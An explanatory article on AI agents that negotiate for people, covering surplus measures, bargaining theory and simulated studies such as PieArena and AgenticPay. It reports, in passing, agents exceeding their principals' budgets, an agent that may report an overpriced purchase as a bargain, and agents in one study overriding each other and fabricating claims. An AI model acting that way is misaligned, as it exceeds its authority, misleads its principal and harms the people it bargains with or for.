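# AI agents that negotiate for people: gains, training, prompting and fairness

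## What a negotiation is and how its outcome is measured

In a negotiation, the parties look for terms that they all prefer to walking away. The terms may cover only the price of a used bicycle or all seven clauses of a job contract. An AI negotiation agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to bargain for a person or a firm. The other side may be a person, such as a car dealer, or another program.

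*Project Deal* (2026) describes an office marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which copies of its model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. One employee wanted a bike and had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for $75. The buyer's agent, in character, complained of holes in its boots and bid $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price. Neither employee had to approve the deal. Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market with different models. In one of them, a smaller and weaker Claude model represented the seller, and the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

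Two sales of one bike prove very little, but they raise most of the questions that researchers now ask about such agents. Do they reach better deals than humans would in the same limited time? How does the outcome change with the strength of the model, and with alignment training, the stage at which developers try to make a model helpful and well behaved? How much do good instructions help? Where does fair bargaining end and manipulation begin? The cowboy pleaded that he did not have much just after announcing a budget of $100. That is at most a *bluff*, a misleading signal about one's own limits or intentions. A false statement about the state of the tyres would be different, because it would misrepresent the bike itself. *Manipulation* is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits the other side's judgement, though there is a lot of room to argue about what that covers.

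Answering any of the four questions requires a way to tell a good deal from a bad one. Whether $65 was a good price for the seller depends on the least the seller would have taken and the most the buyer would have paid for that bike, neither of which came out in the haggling.

### Limits, outside options and surplus

The person or firm an agent negotiates for is the *principal*. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* points out that French law has had rules for this relationship since 1804. Under these rules, the principal authorizes someone to act in his name, and that person may not go beyond the authority given. An AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear how far these rules apply to it.

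A *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates and can commit its principal without asking at each step. The agents in the bike sale were delegates, but many agents are not. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how Meta's agent Muse found a cheaper internet plan and then asked whether it should phone the provider to press for a lower bill, which left the columnist free to say no.

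A party's *outside option* is what it gets if there is no deal. The negotiation literature calls this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The outside option determines the *reservation price*, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. Opening offers are a poor guide to the reservation price. 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money* reports a case in which the agent of CarEdge, a car-buying service, asked a dealer for a total price of $35,195 and settled at $35,800, so the buyer's limit was above the agent's opening offer.

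Suppose, using invented limits, that the bike's seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale. These prices make up the *bargaining zone*, the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option. The *surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond the parties' outside options, which here is $50 whatever the price. The seller gets $35 of it at a price of $65, but only $8 at $38. On these numbers, the weaker model gave the buyer $27 of the surplus without reducing the total. If the buyer's limit had been $25, the bargaining zone would have been empty and the right outcome would have been no deal.

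Negotiators *claim value* when they take a larger part of the surplus and *create value* when they enlarge the joint surplus. When price is the only issue, they can usually only claim value, apart from making sure that a worthwhile sale happens. When there is more than one issue, they can also create value.

### A job offer with two issues

A candidate and an employer are negotiating a start date and a location, and they want opposite things on both. The candidate gets 60 points for their preferred start date and 20 for their preferred location. The employer gets 20 points for its preferred start date and 60 for its preferred location. A partial win on an issue earns a proportional share of its points. Each side also has an outside option worth 30 points, which is another offer for the candidate and another applicant for the employer.

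The natural compromise is to split both issues down the middle. The candidate then gets half of 60 plus half of 20, which is 40 points, and so does the employer. Each is 10 points above the outside option, so the joint surplus is 20. If instead the candidate gets their preferred start date and the employer gets its preferred location, each has 60 points, 30 above the outside option, and the joint surplus is 60. The compromise captures a third of the available surplus, though both sides might well be pleased with it.

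| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Joint surplus | Share of the attainable surplus | Candidate's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 50% |
| Candidate gets the date, employer the location | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100% | 50% |
| Candidate gets three quarters of the date, employer the rest and the location | 45 | 65 | 50 | 83% | 30% |
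| Candidate gets the location, employer the date | 20 | 20 | −20 | none | undefined |
| No deal | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Moving from the compromise to the trade is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that at least one party gains and none loses. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals that can't be improved in this way. The 60–60 trade lies on it because the candidate can get more only by taking back some of the location, and the employer loses three points for every point the candidate gains. Lopsided deals can lie on the frontier too. If the candidate takes the date and half the location, the score is 70 to 30, and the employer has gained nothing over its outside option. Yet no change would help the employer without hurting the candidate. A deal on the frontier leaves no possible gains unused, but it may still divide them unfairly.

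The trade is obvious to anyone who can see both score sheets, but each negotiator sees only one. A candidate who admits that the date matters most invites the employer to charge dearly for it, and if both keep quiet they may drift to the middle. (Theorems on efficient trade show that private information can make some loss unavoidable.)

Realistic cases are more complicated. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts several cases from business-school negotiation courses to test language models against each other and against students. One is a job offer with seven issues, including a special assignment that is possible only with one of the start dates. In another, the candidate values a dollar of signing bonus above a dollar of salary, up to a cap that depends on the candidate's debts, while the bonus costs the employer only slightly more than salary. Shifting pay from salary to bonus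 then creates value, because the candidate gains more than the employer loses. The two sides can also want the same thing on some issues, such as more work in the office, and a negotiator who assumes they disagree may make an unnecessary concession to get it.

### What studies measure

PieArena, by Zhu and colleagues, defines a party's surplus as the value of the deal to that party minus the value of its outside option. The joint surplus is the sum of the parties' surpluses. Most measures that studies report are derived from these quantities.

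The *share of attainable surplus* measures value creation. It is the joint surplus divided by the largest joint surplus possible in that case. The compromise over the job offer scores 33%. In contrast, 23 pairs of MBA students who negotiated one of the PieArena job offers averaged 87%, though that case differs too much from this one for a strict comparison.

The *share of the surplus won* is one party's surplus divided by the joint surplus. It measures value claiming, but it can be misleading on its own. In the third row of the table, the candidate wins only 30% of the surplus, compared with 50% in the compromise, but is 5 points better off. A principal who cares about the result rather than beating the other side should prefer the smaller share in this case.

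*Distance from the frontier* is how much more the parties could have had without loss to either. For the compromise, it is 20 points each. A deal at distance zero can still have less than the full share of attainable surplus. The 45–65 deal is on the frontier but yields only 83% of the largest joint surplus, because gaining the other 10 points would require a deal that is worse for the employer. If the parties could also have adjusted a salary, the candidate could have compensated the employer for accepting such a deal, and both could have gained. This is one reason why results from cases with and without money are hard to compare directly.

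Outside the laboratory, nobody usually knows both sides' limits, so reports give the discount instead. CarEdge offers an example in Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025), saying that its $40-a-month agent brought a dealer's quote for a Toyota RAV4 down from $37,356 to $35,600. The $1,756 saving is measured from a price the dealer chose, and it does not show how much lower the dealer would have gone or what the customer would have achieved alone.

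The simplest measure is the *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. It is also the easiest to misread. In the fourth row of the table, the parties trade the wrong way round and each ends up with 20 points. Both would have done better to walk away, but the agreement still counts as a success in the deal rate.

Language models sometimes agree to deals that a principal should have refused. One PieArena case is designed to have an empty bargaining zone. A prominent family will sell a landmark house only to a buyer who discloses the plans for it and accepts permanent limits on its use, but the buyer needs secrecy and the freedom to redevelop, and no price can resolve that conflict. The researchers had 232 models play both sides of the case six times each. Only 149 walked away every time, and the other 83, more than a third, agreed to a deal at least once. A habit of closing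 deals can therefore easily be mistaken for skill. The figure does not describe the best systems, because the researchers started with 326 chat models listed by one access service and at this stage dropped only those that did not respond reliably, so many small or old models were presumably still included.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer and seller agents haggled over 50 real products in a simulated consumer market, with each product tested at five levels of the buyer's budget. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many deals but at thin margins, and ended with low total profits. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but made too few sales. All of these models are now old. The lowest budget was a fifth below the seller's wholesale cost, so at most four in five negotiations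 could end in a sale that respected both sides' limits.

For this reason careful studies also count *violations of the principal's limits*: deals that exceed a budget or are worse than the outside option. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer in the same simulation who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and whose agent agreed to $900. This counts as a success by deal rate and as a 10% discount, but the buyer owes $400 more than planned. Violations can also become more common while the deal rate stays about the same. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 closed about 96% of its negotiations with or without extra planning steps, but with them the fraction of its deals that were at least as good as its outside option fell from 97.8% to 93.0%.

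Every measure that uses points also depends on a score sheet, which exercises provide and real principals do not. PieArena notes that people often have trouble stating what they want, and that their preferences may not add up issue by issue. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for employees, an agent that had chatted with its principal for five minutes ranked books in the same order as the principal on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for so short a conversation. A deal can therefore score well on the agent's estimate of its principal's preferences and still disappoint the principal.

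### Models, training and prompts

A *language model* is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the estimates are good. It writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. A *base model* has had only this training. Given the opening of a haggle over a bike, it will continue the conversation plausibly, perhaps writing both sides, but it has no particular tendency to follow instructions or serve one party.

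Developers then usually apply alignment training, often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating. The raters typically judge how good an answer is to read, not what a deal earned. Whether a preference for agreeable answers leads the model to bargain less firmly is an empirical question. *Outcome-reward training* uses the same kind of adjustment but computes the reward from the deal reached, for instance from the surplus the agent won.

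Instructions for a particular job go into the *system prompt*, a text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. For its office market, Anthropic had Claude interview each employee for less than ten minutes and used the answers to write that person's system prompt. In the simulated consumer market of Zhu and colleagues, the buyer's prompt lists the product, its features, the retail price and the budget. It instructs the agent to seek the lowest possible price, reject any offer above the budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. Nothing in the set-up except that instruction kept an agent from agreeing to pay more than the budget, which helps explain overspending like that in the iPhone sale. A payment system with a hard cap would have blocked such overspending.

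*Scaffolding* means added steps around a model. In the scaffolded version of PieArena, the model writes private notes before each message. It first records all offers so far and guesses which issues the other side values most, then plans its next turn. The researchers call an agent without these steps a "base agent", which is different from a base model, since the commercial models they tested had already been through alignment training. In one transcript, an employer offers a signing bonus of $40,000 and lowers it to $25,000 a round later. The candidate's agent keeps the $40,000 in its notes as part of the best package so far and makes getting it back the goal of the turn. In its next message, it asks for the $40,000 again and offers to sign the same day.

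## What bargaining theory predicts for AI delegates

Planning notes may help an agent find a better trade, but how much lost value it could recover depends on why human negotiators lose it. They may overlook a good trade, spend too long haggling, hide what a deal is worth to them, or commit to incompatible demands. Economists studied all of these causes long before language models existed, usually by assuming that bargainers calculate perfectly. If even perfect calculators lose value in some situation, greater skill alone will not let an AI delegate recover it.

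### Bargainers with nothing to hide

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a negotiation if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured each side's gain relative to having no agreement and set conditions for a solution. No other available deal may be better for both. If the situation is symmetrical, the gains must be equal. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a list, they must still choose it when other deals are removed. Nash proved that the rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. The scale each side uses to score deals does not matter, because doubling all of one side's gains doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest.

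In the job offer with two issues, where each side's outside option is worth 30 points, splitting both issues evenly gives each side a gain of 10, for a product of 100. Trading the start date for the location gives each side a gain of 30, for a product of 900, and no other deal has a higher product.

The gains need not be equal when the situation is lopsided. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine possessions between them to barter. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If the figures were dollars and the two could also pay each other, Bill could hand over only the book, take the same three things and pay Jack $9. Each would then gain $9, and the total gain would rise from $17 to $18.

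A program that had both score sheets could find such deals almost instantly, so capable delegates should be best at preventing losses that occur simply because negotiators overlook a better deal. The difficulty is that the theory assumes each side has the other's score sheet. Some people also treat Nash's rule as a standard of fairness, which is a separate question.

### Delay and deadlines

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models it as two players taking turns to propose a division of a pie, where each rejection delays any agreement by one round. A *discount factor*, δ, is the present value of a dollar that arrives one round later. An impatient player has a low δ.

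Suppose player 1 gets a share x whenever she proposes, and player 2 gets y whenever he does. If player 2 rejects an offer, he can expect y one round later, which is worth δ2·y to him now. Player 1 therefore offers him exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1·x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

In the used bike example, with its invented surplus of $50, suppose the parties exchange one offer a day. The seller has a discount factor of 0.9, and the buyer, who needs a bike soon, has one of 0.8. If the seller makes the first offer, she gets 0.2/0.28, or 71% of the surplus, which is $35.71. If the buyer makes the first offer, the seller gets 64%, or $32.14.

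If two agents exchange an offer every ten seconds for the same two people, they can fit 8,640 rounds into a day. Each rejected offer then reduces the deal's value to the buyer by about 0.003% instead of 20%, or roughly a tenth of a cent on the full $50. The advantage of opening disappears too, and the seller gets about 68%, or $33.96, whoever goes first. She still gets more than half because the buyer is less patient than she is, and faster bargaining doesn't change either person's patience.

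In a variant of the model, a small difference in the players' costs can decide the whole split. If each round costs each player a fixed amount instead of shrinking the pie, Rubinstein found that a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything. Taken literally, this means that an agent that spends one cent per message and proposes first would take the whole surplus from an agent that spends two. Real markets are unlikely to work like this, since the result requires both sides to know the costs and to reason flawlessly about an endless exchange of offers.

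Rubinstein's players foresee all of this and agree on the first offer, so there is no delay for a faster agent to remove. Other models allow delay even when players are rational and fully informed. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players also earn something in each round without agreement, as a firm and a union might during a dispute, and wasteful outcomes become possible if the players are patient enough. Making offers every few seconds shortens the wait between rounds, which in effect makes the players more patient, so speed does not guarantee an efficient outcome in that model.

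People do delay agreement. In several laboratory experiments, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that agreements bunched in the last seconds before the time limit (*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, 1988). Changes to the experiments that shifted the terms of the deals had much less effect on when people agreed. Agreeing late does little harm if only the terms matter, but pairs who wait until the last moment risk missing the deadline.

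How much of this a delegate could remove depends on why people wait. If they run out of time because they read, think and type slowly, an agent that can exchange a hundred messages in the same ten minutes should help a lot. If they wait because an early concession looks weak, two agents have the same reason to wait, and boredom won't push them to settle sooner.

### Why private information still costs something

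*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the best-known limit on what bargainers can achieve. A seller owns one object that a buyer might want, and each knows only their own reservation price. If both sides take part voluntarily and pursue their own interests, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no procedure can secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. More precisely, the no-subsidy condition requires that the procedure not lose money on average (Wang, 2022).

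Suppose the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100. The buyer values the object more than the seller in half of all pairs, and in those pairs the average difference is 1/3. If exactly those pairs traded, the expected gain across all pairs would be 1/6, or $16.67 per pair.

Now suppose both sides write down a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. If both were honest, they would capture the full gain from trade, but the buyer can get a better price by bidding below his value, and the seller by asking above her cost. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the buyer bids two thirds of his value plus $8.33, and the seller asks two thirds of her cost plus $25. A buyer who would pay $60 therefore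 bids $48.33, and a seller who would take $40 asks $51.67, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20.

With these strategies, a sale happens only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller. The difference d between value and cost has density 1 − d for positive d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, or $14.06, about 84% of the full amount. No procedure without a subsidy does better in this case. The share of pairs that trade falls much further, from 50% to 28%, because the lost sales are those with the least to gain. This is another reason to distrust the deal rate, since a market can lose almost half its worthwhile deals but only a sixth of its value.

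Cleverer agents with more rounds and better arguments can't beat this simple game if both sides remain self-interested and their information remains private. Take any bargaining procedure, and suppose each side plays its best strategy against the other, including any new tactic it has devised. A mediator could ask both sides for their true limits and then play those strategies for them. Neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator already bargains as well as possible on its behalf. So every procedure has the same results as some scheme in which both sides report their limits truthfully, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to all such schemes.

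Getting the buyer to reveal his true value and the seller to reveal his true cost, while completing every worthwhile sale, requires a subsidy. A scheme can do this by charging the buyer the seller's cost and paying the seller the buyer's value, so that neither can get a better price by lying. In the example, the buyer pays $40 and the seller gets $60, so someone else has to provide the other $20. Averaged over all pairs, the required subsidy is 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade.

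The 84% applies to this particular case and isn't a forecast for real negotiations. If all sellers would take $50 and all buyers would pay it, a fixed price of $50 would lose none of the gains from trade. Bargaining over several things also changes the problem. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) examines two parties and two assets, where each party's private information has three dimensions instead of one.

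Even with a single object, there are ways around the limit. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the impossibility depends on a standard assumption about money, roughly that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they have already paid. If the two parties are risk-averse enough, for instance, they can trade efficiently. Earlier research that the paper reviews establishes that the loss also vanishes as the number of buyers and sellers becomes large. An AI delegate could help here, because it can contact fifty sellers where its principal might have called three. It could also prove its principal's price limit, for example with a competing written offer, so that the limit is no longer private information.

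Two agents that told each other the truth could also exceed the 84%, though a less honest opponent could easily exploit either of them. Alignment training might therefore change the total surplus as well as the split, but this needs to be tested in experiments. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and specialised statistical agents in a trading game with private values. Even the statistical agents reached only 74% of the full-information optimum in the simplest version of the game.

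### A delegate that cannot back down

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of action. If a buyer can prove that he cannot pay more than $50, a seller who would accept $30 has to take the $50 or lose the sale. Schelling pointed out that a bargaining agent can create such a commitment in two ways. The principal can give the agent visible instructions that are hard to change, or the agent can have incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

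Software seems well suited to making commitments, but an AI delegate's commitment is credible only if the other side can check its instructions and believes that the principal won't change them and that the model will follow them. The agents that overspent their budgets in the simulated consumer market give some reason to doubt that last condition. A hard cap in the payment system would be more convincing than a spending limit in the prompt.

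If both sides use this tactic, they can lose a deal that both would have welcomed. Suppose the bike's seller would accept $30 but sends a delegate that can't go below $60, and the buyer would pay $80 but sends one that can't go above $50. The delegates can't agree, so the two sides lose the whole $50 of surplus. Either commitment would have worked against a flexible opponent. The danger is greatest when both sides commit before either can see what the other has done, and using faster agents doesn't remove it.

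Even without fixed demands, the choice of a delegate is a strategic move. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz construct an example in which two parties choose between expensive and cheap models for a contract negotiation. The second party can also add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Each party's best choice is the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and both earn 3.90. Both would earn more with the expensive models and no tool, the first party 3.91 and the second 4.23. Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the second party's payoff to 3.85, so that party has a reason to oppose the ban. The payoffs are invented, so the example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

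### Making a clash less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way to reduce the damage from incompatible demands without the parties first agreeing on who should give way. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 points and the other gets −5, so both representatives will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

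The countries can agree to give their representatives new instructions, which are to choose between demanding and yielding without an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives therefore face the same payoffs as before, but a clash no longer leads to war, and each country actually gets 1 point from it.

| Representatives' choices | Countries' payoffs by default (Aliceland, Bobbesia) | Scores in the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
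|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

This is a *safe Pareto improvement* because neither country does worse, and both may do better, however the representatives would have played the original game. In the symmetrical equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one game in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to believe these odds. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that each side may expect the other to back down, in which case no ordinary compromise looks attractive to both. A safe improvement doesn't require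 them to agree on who would back down.

The argument assumes that the representatives ignore options that are always worse, such as going without an army in the original game, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people play, and the same could be true of language models. A model told to "treat this harmless clash as a war" may not bargain as it would under the threat of a real war.

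The instructions must also be binding, visible and conditional. Each representative follows the new instructions only if the other has analogous ones, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under suitable conditions neither country then gains by deviating alone. Programs that can read each other's code come closer to meeting these requirements than human envoys do, but a commercial model with a private prompt is not as transparent.

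Whether parties would agree to such an arrangement remains an open question. Several safe improvements may exist, and the parties may prefer different ones. If one version let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully after a clash, Aliceland would favour it and Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever improvement the other demands, because it would often still gain. A harder problem is that if clashes are harmless, each country has a reason to appoint a tougher representative. The other country may foresee this and refuse to take part.

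Some games also leave little room for safe improvements. If one side's victory is already on the Pareto frontier, the loser can't do better unless the winner does worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method with side payments and contracts with outsiders. In one of their games, each player loses 9 points in a clash. Their scheme reduces this loss to 2 and raises the loser's payoff in a one-sided victory from 1 to 3. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger, but this doesn't show whether people or language models would accept them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation instead. The programs keep their original plans unless those plans would collide, in which case they switch to something better for both.

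### When the delegate misreads its principal

All these models assume that a delegate knows exactly what its principal wants. In practice, it has to work from a prompt or a short interview. Suppose the candidate's agent in the job offer mixes up the two issues and believes that the location is worth 60 points to the candidate and the start date 20. Those are the employer's actual priorities, so the negotiation looks like a pure conflict to the agent. It doesn't see that both sides would gain if the candidate gave way on location in return for the start date.

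If both agents apply Nash's rule to these mistaken scores, they could settle on any deal that appears to give each side 40 points. One such deal gives the candidate the preferred start date and a third of the location, and is actually worth 67 points to the candidate. Another gives the candidate none of the date and two thirds of the location, and is actually worth 13, far below the candidate's outside option of 30. The candidate's agent scores both deals the same, and the employer gets 40 points from either.

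Greater bargaining skill doesn't correct this mistake and can make its effects worse. An agent that bargains hard for the location will readily give up the start date to get it. Errors about the reservation price also cause harm. If a buyer would pay up to $80 but the agent believes the limit is $65, it rejects prices between the two that the buyer would have accepted. If it believes the limit is $95, it may pay more than $80 and report the purchase as a bargain.

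Anthropic's book-trading agents often misjudged which books their principals preferred, even after short chats with them. The obvious remedy is to ask the principal more questions, but this takes more of the principal's time. Exchanging offers in seconds doesn't shorten the questioning.

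## Simulated negotiations between AI agents

In a simulated negotiation, language models play both sides on behalf of invented people. Each model's prompt states exactly what every possible term is worth to the person it represents, which avoids the problem of an agent misunderstanding what that person wants. Because the researchers set these values for both sides, a short program can calculate the best possible deal and compare it with the one the agents reached.

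Simulated negotiations are cheap to run in large numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models. This let them vary one feature at a time, such as who makes the first offer, and repeat each combination in their main experiment fifteen times per model. Doing the same with people would require filling almost 20,000 negotiating roles.

The agreements reached in these simulations don't affect real people. The invented principals know exactly what they want and have told their agents all of it, unlike the employees in Anthropic's book trade. A good score therefore shows that an agent can bargain when it has been given a correct account of its principal's preferences. The opponent is also a model, often a copy of the agent, and may concede more or less easily than a car dealer would.

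### How much of the available value agents find

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a set of 160 simulated negotiations over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each agent sees a picture and description of the product, its principal's price limit, and how much its principal values other terms, such as delivery time, return policy or the length of a lease. In every round, each agent sends a message and a complete contract. They reach a deal when both propose the same contract.

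A contract's value to the buyer is the most the buyer would pay minus the actual price, plus the value of the other terms to the buyer. Its value to the seller is the price minus the seller's cost, plus the value of the other terms to the seller, which is often negative. The price cancels out when the two values are added to get the joint surplus. For example, if fast delivery is worth $12 to the buyer and costs the seller $5, including it adds $7 to the joint surplus at any price. A program can find the largest joint surplus just by picking the option with the highest combined value for each term.

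Liu and colleagues had each of five models play both buyer and seller. The agents almost always reached an agreement, and at most 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time. The average share of the attainable surplus captured by the agreed contracts ranged from 57% for the open model InternVL3-38B to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If negotiations that failed or left one side worse off than no deal count as zero, the averages fall to 54% for Gemini, 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for InternVL3-38B. Since few negotiations timed out, most of this drop presumably comes from contracts that one principal should have refused.

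Liu and colleagues also measured how many deals came within about 5% of the Pareto frontier. Unlike in the job offer with two issues, only deals with the largest joint surplus are on the frontier here, because the price can compensate either side. Of Claude's agreements, 21.2% were that close, compared with 14.5% of GPT-5.4's. A deal also counted as fair if the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. An equal split of the full surplus gives 0.25, and the test is lenient enough that a 70–30 split passes. Even so, only 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair, and no model exceeded 8.9%. About three in five of Claude's efficient deals therefore gave one side roughly 70% of the surplus or more.

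Gemini had the benchmark's highest score, 42.3 out of 100. A valid deal earns 20 points plus up to 80 for quality, less 1% for each round after the first. Quality is four times the product of the two sides' shares of the attainable surplus, so the score isn't the percentage of the value that the agents found. A first-round deal that captured 60% of the surplus and split it evenly would score 48.8, while one that captured all of it but gave everything to one side would score 20. The ranking of the best models also depends on how the researchers value the terms. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts on the assumption that additional benefits are worth progressively less, Claude moved slightly ahead of Gemini.

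Capable models leave a third of the surplus unused, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a failure to uncover the other side's preferences and make trades based on them. Before each message, their agents wrote a private estimate of the opponent's price limit and tactics. On a sample of 32 tasks, these notes raised the score of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from 20.3 to 24.5, and a more elaborate simulation of the opponent raised it only to 25.9. The instructions may be part of the cause, because they told the agents to keep their preferences confidential, so an agent whose principal cared most about delivery could only hint at this through its offers.

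Scores also fell as the markets grew, from an average of 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with more buyers or sellers, although bargaining theory suggests that larger markets should lose less. Liu and colleagues compared each result with the best deal available to any pair in the market, so agents in larger markets had to find the right partner as well as the right terms.

The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments came much closer to the best possible deal. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity, which affects their joint profit, and a total payment, which divides that profit between them. Each unit costs half its resale price and is worthless if unsold, so the last unit is worth making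 only if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order therefore equals average demand. It yields a joint profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low.

Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with copies of themselves. They compared the results with the game's equilibrium, which is how perfectly rational players would play if they updated their beliefs after every offer. Those players would capture practically all the surplus in an average of 1.25 rounds. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus, but took 2.98 rounds. Nearly two thirds of the missing surplus was lost to poor terms, about a quarter to failed negotiations, and the rest to contracts that lost money for one side.

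The sellers' opening offers help explain the extra rounds. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, so a rejection reveals that demand is low. The models playing the seller instead opened at 60.5 units on average, which is close to the midpoint between the two possible orders and is the wrong quantity for either type of buyer.

Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which reduced the value of a deal with every extra round. After this discount, the models kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the equilibrium players. A firm probably wouldn't lose a third of its profits to such delays, because two programs can exchange three offers in less than a minute. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. That figure would be more realistic if a manager had to approve each offer.

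The gap between 95% here and 57–67% in AgenticPay probably comes more from the tasks than from the models, since both experiments included recent OpenAI and Google systems. The supply-chain agents received the formulas for both sides' profits and only had to discover the level of demand, while AgenticPay's agents had to work out the secret value of several terms. Conversation made only a modest difference in the supply-chain game, where the models still captured 92.8% of the surplus when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers.

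### One agent for everyone, or one each

Some losses might disappear if the parties shared an agent instead of each sending their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared the two arrangements using five frontier models and 77 scenarios. The simulated users had to share a compute budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for changes to a software release. Groups with separate agents did worse in all four settings than groups with a single coordinating agent. When the separate agents couldn't communicate, they failed completely in two of the settings, and a substantial gap remained even when they could.

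This could result from conflicting interests, with each agent helping its own user at the group's expense. It could also result from poor coordination, which would have hurt the agents even if they had all wanted the same thing. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because the coordinator both knows everyone's goals and has no other agents to negotiate with. Paliskara and Namchittai observed agents stalling as the groups grew and overriding one another's actions, which looks like poor coordination. The agents also fabricated claims, which might be a competitive tactic, although language models sometimes make things up without any apparent motive.

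Poor coordination can do harm even when agents' interests don't conflict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The group would have done better if its members had pursued their own interests more effectively. Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

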